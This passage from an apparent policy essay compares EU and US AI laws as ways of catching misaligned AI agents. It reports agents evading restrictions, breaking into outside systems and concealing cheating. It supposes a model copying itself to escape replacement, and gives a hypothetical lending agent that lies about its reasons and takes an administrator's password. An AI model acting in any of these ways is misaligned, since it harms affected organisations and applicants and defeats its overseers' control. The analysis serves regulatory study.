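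The 2026 amendment went further by banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if making such images is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system's design, training or capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators evidently saw that a provider could deny intending its system to make such images. They could conceivably write a similar rule for agents that evade oversight, but a concealed goal is much harder for a regulator to recognise than a forbidden image.

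### Whether the existing rules are enough

Nannini and colleagues defend legislators' decision not to define agents in the Act. They argue that legislators chose a technology-neutral definition of "AI system" so that they would not have to rewrite it whenever AI architectures change, and that an agent meets every element of it. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on its field of work, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. They illustrate this with a survey of nine kinds of agent.

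| Kind of agent | Typical actions | Position under the Act's rules for systems |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks CVs, drafts rejections | High-risk |
| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Answers questions, issues refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if built into credit or insurance decisions |
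| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Transparency duties |

The ranking is sensible if the aim is to protect job applicants and borrowers, but it is nearly the reverse of a ranking by misalignment risk. A coding agent with access to a terminal and cloud servers has the most opportunity to do what OpenAI's agents did, yet the duties that apply to it are among the lightest in the table. Other EU laws, including those on cybersecurity, may add further duties, as may the Act's separate rules for the underlying model.

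Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems and that many are not high-risk. They object that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear limits when it reaches the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that provider and user have distinct roles. Agents fit these assumptions poorly. Anthropic's agent for running a vending machine, a use not listed in Annex III, did much better in a second trial at the company's own offices, with improved models and better oversight tools. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An assessment based on the trial at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the newspaper.

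They also consider the Act's oversight duties ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A company buys an agent to save its staff from checking every step, so closer supervision makes it less useful. The company can still oversee the agent by requiring approval only for steps such as payments or deletions, but someone has to know in advance which steps are dangerous.

The two papers agree more than this suggests. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An agent that accumulates memories of past tasks may gradually behave differently without anyone changing its code. If the provider can't trace this drift, it can't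 tell whether the agent has been substantially modified and needs a new assessment.

Nannini and colleagues want providers to start with a complete list of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. Whether this is possible depends mostly on the agent's permissions. If ordinary software outside the model limits a refund agent to looking up orders and repaying at most 50 euros, the provider can list everything the agent can do, and the list stays accurate even if the model pursues the wrong goal. Nobody can write such a list for an agent with a web browser and permission to run any code. The Act's existing approach can therefore work for the refund agent, but Gardhouse and colleagues are right about the agent that can run any code.

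In a footnote to their April 2026 paper, Nannini and colleagues describe a system that changes its own goals or field of use without outside control as "the domain of science fiction". The following month, OpenAI's agents began getting past their restrictions. It is debatable whether they changed their goals, but they were working outside the field OpenAI had set for them.

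## Rules aimed at the model itself: frontier AI laws

The rules described so far hardly apply to OpenAI's agents. Frontier AI laws might, because they cover a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The main ones are the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of them defines an automated decision, but these laws and the EU code of practice accompanying the AI Act refer to concerns of alignment researchers, such as deception, evading control and circumventing oversight.

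### The case for regulating the model

Sorting AI systems by use works for face recognition because the use largely determines the harm. It works less well for an ability or unwanted tendency that every product built on a model inherits. For example, the same model can find security flaws for a bank or a thief, and an agent may use that skill unprompted when it gets stuck on a task. If 5,000 companies build on a model that tends to hide its mistakes, each sees a few odd cases, while the developer can test for the tendency directly and retrain the model once. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that the developer of an agent's underlying model can deal with some risks more effectively than the many firms downstream.

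Developers also test models for months before release, often with safeguards switched off to find out what the models can do, and outsiders know little about this period. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, explained the purpose of SB 53 in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* by saying that governments cannot track or respond to the risks unless developers disclose what their systems can do and how they manage those risks.

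Nobody can tell by looking at a half-trained model whether it will deceive people, so a law that applied only to deceptive models would apply to no one until somebody had proved the deception. Legislators therefore based coverage on the size of the training run, which is easy to measure, and made the search for dangerous properties one of the duties that follow. Health services similarly use age to decide whom to test for cancer, inviting everyone over 50 even though most of them don't have it.

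### Size as the way in

Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Article 51 of the AI Act creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

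operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Two trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens give 2.4 × 10²⁶, which is above every threshold. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and the result doesn't depend on how the model is marketed. By Schuett's standards, the test is precise and practicable but only loosely connected to the danger.

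The EU's threshold is more flexible than the American ones. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model has reached the threshold, and may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also find that a model has high-impact capabilities based on other features, including its training data, benchmark results and reach in the EU market.

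The Act's underlying definition changes as the technology advances, because capabilities are high-impact only if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is an odd way to define a danger, since a model that could help with a serious cyberattack in 2025 will be just as able to help in 2028, when it is no longer among the most advanced.

The American laws also set a revenue threshold. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" with some duties, but the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The threshold is meant to exempt start-ups from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, sold nothing and used its models only for its own research. That laboratory would have no duty to assess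 the risks of using its models internally.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses and does not mention goals or deception.

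Recital 110 shows that the drafters had alignment in mind. Its list of risks includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as well as models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital creates no duty of its own, but Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them in tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Neither Article 51 nor Article 55 mentions alignment.

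The detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, which the Commission's AI Office was responsible for organising. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can find another way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

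The code lists capabilities (things a model can do) and propensities (things it tends to do) to help developers find the sources of these risks. The capabilities include evading human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, "power-seeking", and "lawlessness", which roughly means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code also covers collusion between AI systems, and that developers must test models with the tools an agent would have, over whole sequences of actions.

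Of the texts compared here, the code comes closest to the vocabulary of alignment research, but it only obliges a developer to consider the properties it lists. Suppose a developer tells its model in a simulated office that a newer version will replace it, and in 3 of 1,000 runs the model copies itself to a backup server. Under the code, the developer has to take this into account, estimate the possible harm, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. Whether 3 in 1,000 is unacceptable depends on risk tiers that the developer itself defines.

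### Evasion and deception in California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts similar ideas into the statute itself. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, contains the definition on which most of it depends. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

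- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The absence of a human, a criterion in Article 22 of the GDPR, is therefore also part of a description of dangerous conduct here. A model that evades control is covered even if it commits no other crime, but only when the harm is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

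The duties that concern future harm can apply before anything on that scale has happened, because a risk can be foreseeable without a precedent. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These duties apply even if the developer hasn't sold the model, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run.

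A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty is harder to trigger, because most of the listed incidents require that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has materialized. The exception is a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This is the clearest case in American law of a model's deception having legal consequences even if nobody is harmed.

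The clause covers deception only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Without the condition about evaluations, the office would receive a report every time a safety researcher provoked a lie. But people look hardest for deception in evaluations, so much of what developers find will probably be exempt. The model must also deceive its developer, so the clause doesn't cover an agent that lies to a customer's staff to keep a project going.

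### New York's shorter deadline

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York.

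The amendment brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's SB 53. The original test for a covered model combined 10²⁶ operations with $100 million of computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's definition. Lawmakers also removed independent audits. Under the June 2025 text, a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, could count as a safety incident if this was evidence of a higher risk of serious harm. The final act follows California's narrower list of safety incidents.

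New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, 72 hours compared with 15 days, according to MultiState. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the terms on which Hochul signed the act, under which the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer that takes two months to make that determination may therefore still report on time. New York has also created an office for the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk, within its Department of Financial Services, which is used to examining banks.

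| Law | What brings a model into scope | Where alignment properties appear | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Recital 110 and the voluntary code | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties need revenue above $500 million | Risk assessments and the list of reportable incidents | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage; lower for some incident reports |
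| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, with a link to New York | Much as in California | Much as in California |

The size thresholds in all three laws apply whether or not a model has ever deceived anyone, so a small model that lies constantly falls outside them, though the Commission could in principle designate it.

### The summer's incidents as a test case

OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. It describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and calls the episode a "warning shot".

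Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This explanation is plausible for some of the runs, but an older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, whereas the newest model stopped when it reached that conclusion.

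In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also got into three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

SB 53 would treat these cases differently. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and tried to conceal cheating, which looks like deception to subvert monitoring. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that nothing demonstrated a higher risk of a catastrophe on the statute's scale, though this would be hard to square with its talk of a warning to the world. Claude, on Anthropic's account, mostly misunderstood where it was. Such a model deceives nobody and doesn't evade its developer's control in any ordinary sense, so unless someone was injured there was probably nothing to report. Yet the outside organisations suffered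 much the same harm in both cases, because an AI agent broke in without any human having told it to attack them.

The reporting deadline would also have been hard to apply, because it is debatable whether a company has "discovered" an incident when one of its teams has seen something strange. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security alert in early July did not understand its significance.

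### Brussels and the research exemption

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Drawing on a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said the first requests covered matters such as security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

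On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

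The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exclusion for pre-market research and testing. All the incidents happened during tests, and some of the models were internal. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around events such as placing something on the market, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. The companies could also argue that the Act requires developers to attack their models in tests, and that they may test less if they risk a fine whenever a test goes wrong.

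The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Recital 110 supports this, stating that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the violation could instead be a failure to assess risk during internal research, rather than the test itself. On that view, a developer may run dangerous experiments but must first consider whether its containment will hold.

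Lawyers were already debating whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models before these events. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways of reading the Act's scope so that it covers models a company uses only in-house. The memo also examines the objections and finds the research exception particularly complicated. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it is used only internally. Both sides can cite Recital 97, which exempts a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

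The Commission's case is strongest for a model that was already on the market when the test ran, or that came from the same pre-training run as such a model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the Hugging Face incident, so whether it had been released by then could matter a good deal. The case is weakest for a model that a company trained from scratch for research and never sold. If that model is exempt, a developer could keep its most capable system in-house for years without following the rules written for such systems.

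Even if the Commission won, it would still be unclear which orders would be useful. The AI Office can restrict a model's sale or have it recalled, but this achieves little if nobody can buy the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also reply that they have fixed the problem or moved on to another model. He suggested that regulators spell out what they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has solved the safety problem. Cutting off access would at least address what went wrong in both companies' tests.

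### Who checks the developer

Developers run and interpret the tests, then decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether an incident is serious enough to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the discretion left to developers in the EU could weaken the limits on agents.

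This is the same problem that New York City had with hiring software, at much higher stakes. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Soares, the AI Act required OpenAI to report an incident in May in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, an outside service for sharing software, but OpenAI didn't report it. Anthropic, however, found its three incidents through its own search. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so a regulator relying on their complaints would not have learned of the incidents.

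Defenders of these laws can reply that self-assessment carries more legal weight once the company has to publish it. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The EU goes further, because the code gives independent evaluators a role and the AI Office can demand access to a model and test it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the powers exist but that the office lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

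The reply is convincing for the EU if the AI Office gets enough staff. It is weaker for California, where a developer can comply by writing a vague framework and following it, and where a statement that relies in good faith on a poor test is lawful. The office in charge receives summaries of the developer's assessments, but the act doesn't require it to examine the model.

### Models below the line

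A threshold based on training computation also misses smaller models that come to match larger ones. Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the computation. SB 53 counts a model's original training run and later modifications, but it doesn't mention the computation used to train a separate teacher model. It also doesn't count the computation a model uses when it runs after training. According to OpenAI, the agents behind most of the Hugging Face incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, so a smaller model given more time might be able to do some of the same things. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

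In AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislature finds that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Supporters of the threshold can reasonably argue that dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. If regulators learn about them there, everyone else has some warning, perhaps a year, before cheaper models can do the same. The warning helps only if someone uses the time, for instance to repair the software that agents have learned to break into. It doesn't help much against an open-source model whose developer has no reporting duty and whose users can remove its safeguards.

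The EU can respond by designating a smaller model, but it would first have to know that the model was dangerous. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training computation and revenue meet the first two requirements fairly well, although outsiders often have to estimate the computation. A definition based on a model's tendency to deceive would meet none of the three at present, because a developer cannot know before training what tendencies the model will have.

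## One lending agent tested against every definition

The laws compared so far regulate such different things that their overlap is hard to see. An invented example makes it easier to see, because the facts can be changed one at a time. Suppose a bank licenses a frontier model from a developer and builds an agent on it. The agent assesses loan applications and does routine tasks in the bank's databases. The bank has told it to keep defaults below 2 per cent of loans and never to use an applicant's postcode, because postcodes are often a proxy for race.

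1. The agent refuses a loan, and nobody reviews the refusal.
2. The agent recommends a refusal, and an underwriter, the employee responsible for the decision, approves it within seconds.
3. The underwriter again approves within seconds, but the agent has lied. It has learned that postcodes predict defaults and that underwriters send back any file that mentions one. To meet its 2 per cent target it uses the postcode anyway, and gives "short employment history" as the reason.
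4. While removing duplicate customer records, the agent finds that it has no access to one database. It takes an administrator's password from an old log file and finishes the job. It makes no decision about anyone.
5. An unreleased version of the model does the same thing in the developer's laboratory, while tidying the developer's own databases.

The control is a points formula that bank employees wrote by hand. It has no goals or hidden behavior. It adds up points for income, savings and years in the same job, and rejects any applicant with fewer than 60.

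Cases 3, 4 and 5 involve misalignment. The agent with the password gets around a limit that people had set, which is at least a mild form of oversight evasion, even if it is pursuing the bank's own goal. In cases 1 and 2 the agent does what the bank asked, though the result may be unfair.

The bank lends to people in the EU, Colorado and California, and the model is above every size threshold. The table treats every law as if it were in force, although some are not yet. "Covered" means that the law applies and its duties address what goes wrong. "Partly helpful" means that the law applies but its duties address only some of the problem, and "unhelpful" means that it applies but its duties address none of it.

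| Case | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado's 2026 act | California's ADMT rules | Pentagon directive | AI Act's high-risk rules | Frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal without review | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered, unhelpful |
| 2. Approval within seconds | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered, unhelpful |
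| 3. Approval within seconds, false reason | Probably covered, partly helpful | Probably covered, partly helpful | Probably covered, partly helpful | Not covered | Covered, partly helpful | Covered, partly helpful |
| 4. Password at the bank | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the same agent assesses loans, partly helpful | Covered, partly helpful |
| 5. Password in the laboratory | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in California, disputed in the EU, partly helpful |
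| Control: points formula | Covered | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover the lending agent.

### The underwriter's few seconds

Article 22 probably covers case 2 because nobody can consider an applicant's data in a few seconds. The bank might argue that the underwriter had already studied the file, but it would need records to prove this. California's definition probably covers it too, because the reviewer must analyse the output, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026).

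California's rules might not apply to a real bank at all, because they exempt data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That data includes most of what people write in a consumer loan application. The table ignores this exemption because it doesn't depend on how the bank makes decisions. Colorado's act applies to various data sets that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). It has no equivalent to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption, according to the law firm Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*, and it also drops the special treatment that the 2024 act gave banks.

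Whether Colorado's act covers the agent depends on rules the state is still writing. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two standards for when an output "materially influences" a decision. Under the trivial-impact standard, an output falls outside the act only if its effect on the outcome is trivial or incidental. The larger-role standard can also exclude an output if independent information played a significantly larger role.

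Both standards presume influence if the output is about the applicant, the decision-maker sees it before or while deciding, and the outcome matches it. Case 2 meets all three conditions. Under the larger-role standard, the bank could rebut the presumption by showing that an underwriter with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the refusal. An underwriter can't do that review in a few seconds, so the act probably covers case 2 under either standard.

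The department chose the larger-role standard in its interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw's submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). If the department keeps that standard, Colorado's law will be closer to California's than the statute suggests, because a careful review could take a decision outside the act. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, had asked the department to go further and base the test on human involvement.

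Crenshaw still objects that the presumption treats underwriters as influenced by the software even when they reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is logically fair, since agreement doesn't prove influence. But the bank can keep records of what its underwriters read, while a rejected applicant has no way to show what influenced the underwriter, so it seems reasonable to make the bank produce the evidence.

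### The false reason

The laws on automated decisions address the lie in case 3 indirectly, through their rules on explanations. The GDPR and California's rules entitle people to an explanation of how the system reached its result. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) has the most detailed requirements. Under the draft, a refusal letter must give the principal reasons specifically and must not be false or misleading. If a reason was an inference from personal data, the letter must identify both the inference and the data. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects a job applicant because of inferences from employment history and location.

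An accurate letter to the applicant in case 3 would therefore have to mention the postcode. The bank's letter instead cites a short employment history, which is specific and plausible but not the real reason. The bank copied that reason from the agent's notes, so it breaks the rule without knowing it.

Colorado is unlikely to make such a case a priority, because the bank didn't intend to mislead anyone. Crenshaw quotes the department's promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust to the rules. Focusing on companies' intentions makes sense when only people can lie, but in this case the agent lied.

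The applicant can also ask for a human review. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the August draft would prohibit the reviewer from using ADMT in the review. A reviewer who reads the applicant's payslips instead of the agent's notes might see four years in the same job and overturn the refusal. That would help this applicant, but the reviewer would probably conclude that the agent had made a mistake about employment. To discover that the agent was using postcodes, someone would have to compare many files or rerun old applications with only the postcodes changed.

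The AI Act's high-risk rules require the bank, as the agent's provider, to design the agent so that overseers can interpret its output correctly. An agent that hides its real reason for a decision doesn't meet this requirement, but here too the bank has to find the lie before it can act.

### The password

Case 4 is outside the three laws on automated decisions because the agent doesn't decide anything about a person. Colorado's act expressly excludes data-processing tasks that neither produce an inference about a consumer nor materially influence a consequential decision. If the agent had merged the records of two customers with the same name, and the bank later refused one of them because of the other's debts, the act could apply to the refusal, but still not to the use of the password.

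Whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply depends on how the bank has organised its software. High-risk status applies to a whole system, so an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness remains high-risk while it tidies databases. The rules wouldn't apply to a separate agent used for tidying, even if it ran on the same model and took the same password, because removing duplicate records is not a listed use.

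If the rules do apply, they help somewhat. Nannini and colleagues describe a draft cybersecurity standard under the Act on limiting AI systems' permissions. One example is an email agent that needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. The bank could restrict its agent in the same way, but an agent that finds an administrator's password can get past any restriction the password lifts.

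The frontier laws cover the model in cases 1 to 4, but their duties fall on its developer rather than the bank. Under Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues cite, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 8 × 10²⁵, far more than a bank would use to adapt a model to lending. The bank knows about the password, but the frontier laws don't require it to report the incident, and the developer, which does have duties, may never hear about it. Even if it did, the harm would be much too small to count as catastrophic. The laws still help somewhat, because they, or the EU's code, lead developers to look for a tendency to evade oversight before customers encounter it.

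These laws do little about the unfair refusals in cases 1 and 2. They help a little more in case 3, because under the EU's code, developers should consider whether a model tends to act against people's intentions. California's duty to report deception doesn't apply, because this agent deceived an underwriter rather than its developer.

California's SB 53 fits the laboratory case best, because its risk assessments also cover models that a large developer uses internally. Taking the password probably wouldn't require an incident report by itself, since the model didn't deceive anyone to get it. In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover an unreleased model. Colorado's act wouldn't apply even if the laboratory were testing a lending tool, because the act exempts developers who build and use a tool solely for research, as long as the research involves no real consequential decisions.

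### The points formula

Article 22 and California's definition cover the formula because it refuses applicants without human involvement. Colorado excludes calculators, as well as spreadsheets that require human analysis, but a program that refuses applicants by itself is hard to describe as either.

Crenshaw wants the department to confirm that tools applying fixed human criteria, such as cut-off rules, are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. This argument is closer to alignment research than anything in the act is, because much of the worry about AI agents is that they can choose their own means, which a formula can't do. But accepting the argument would also exempt crude calculations like Robodebt's.

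The AI Act probably doesn't cover the formula, because people wrote all the formula's rules. Whether the Act applied would be less clear if the bank had used a statistical method to work out the points from past loans.

Colorado's explanation duties suit the points formula better than they suit any of the agents. The draft rules require a bank that relied on a risk score to disclose the score, for example 82 out of 100, and the data behind it. A bank using the formula can do this easily, and the score it discloses is the actual reason for the refusal.

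### A lie makes less difference than a slower reviewer

Cases 2 and 3 differ only in the agent's lie, and every law that covers one also covers the other. The bank has the same duties in both cases, but the lie affects whether it has met them.

The time the underwriter spends matters more. If the underwriter reads the applicant's payslips and bank statements for 20 minutes before agreeing with the agent, Article 22 and California's ADMT rules probably no longer apply, and under the larger-role standard Colorado's act may not either. The AI Act's high-risk rules still apply. The underwriter in case 3 could read just as carefully and still not discover the role of the postcode, particularly if the agent's note makes a few gaps in employment look important. The same three laws would then not cover the deceptive agent, just as they would not cover the honest one.

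The three laws on automated decisions give the wrong results in cases 1 and 4 if they are used as tests for misalignment. All three apply in case 1, where the agent refuses loans exactly as the bank told it to, and none applies in case 4, where the agent takes the password and gets around a restriction. Both results are right for laws about the treatment of loan applicants.

The next table shows how many of the three misaligned cases (3, 4 and 5) and the three others (1, 2 and the control) each law covers. The totals include cases that are probably covered and, under the frontier laws, the disputed laboratory case. They assume that the bank uses one agent for both jobs.

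| Law | Misaligned cases covered | Other cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Colorado's 2026 act | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| California's ADMT rules | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pentagon directive | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Frontier laws | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Six invented cases can show the direction of a law's errors, but not how often it would be right in practice. As tests for misalignment, Article 22 and the two states' rules are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, because they cover software that evaluates people even if it isn't misaligned and miss misaligned software that doesn't evaluate people. The AI Act's high-risk rules have both faults too, though they miss less when a misaligned agent has a listed use. The Pentagon directive is under-inclusive here because the example contains no weapon. It would do better, and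 most of the other laws would do worse, if the example were a drone that attacked the wrong trucks.

The frontier laws do best, but mainly because they cover everything that a large model does. They don't distinguish the honest agent from the deceptive one either. They would also no longer cover the agent if the bank switched to a model below the size thresholds that behaved the same way, although the Commission could still designate that model in the EU. Nannini and colleagues report that the model's autonomy and use of tools could be decisive in that designation.

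The choice between these laws depends partly on a factual question, which is how often careful reviewers catch the agent's errors. Article 22 and California's rules make most sense if an underwriter who reads for 20 minutes usually notices when the agent is wrong. If careful underwriters mostly agree with the agent even when it is wrong, the case is stronger for the AI Act, whose duties apply however carefully anyone reviews the output.

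The AI Act's high-risk rules tie danger mainly to a system's use, while the frontier laws tie it mainly to the model. If a model takes stray passwords at every company that uses it, the developer is in the best position to fix the problem, but if it does so only at a bank that leaves passwords in log files and rewards finished tasks, the bank can do more. The size thresholds are also based on the assumption that larger models are more dangerous. A law that treated case 3 differently from case 2 would work only if a bank or regulator could show, reliably and at a reasonable cost, that the agent's stated reason was not its real one.

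## Does a human reviewer reduce the risk?

Article 22 and California's ADMT rules don't apply when a person carefully reviews the decision, and the AI Act's high-risk rules require human oversight. All three therefore depend on people noticing when software goes wrong.

### Green's two objections

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green read 41 laws, bills and other official documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, while others require that an official be able to overrule the software. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the software and does not rely on it too much.

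Green's first objection is that people are bad at reviewing software's decisions. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges who receive risk scores for defendants tend to make the opposite mistake, often detaining people whom the software recommended releasing. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Governments often buy prediction software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. The power to overrule the software helps only if the staff can tell when it is wrong, which may be harder than doing the original task.

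The second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes bad software look acceptable and gives its buyers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the responsibility lay mainly with the people who sold such a system and those who chose to use it.

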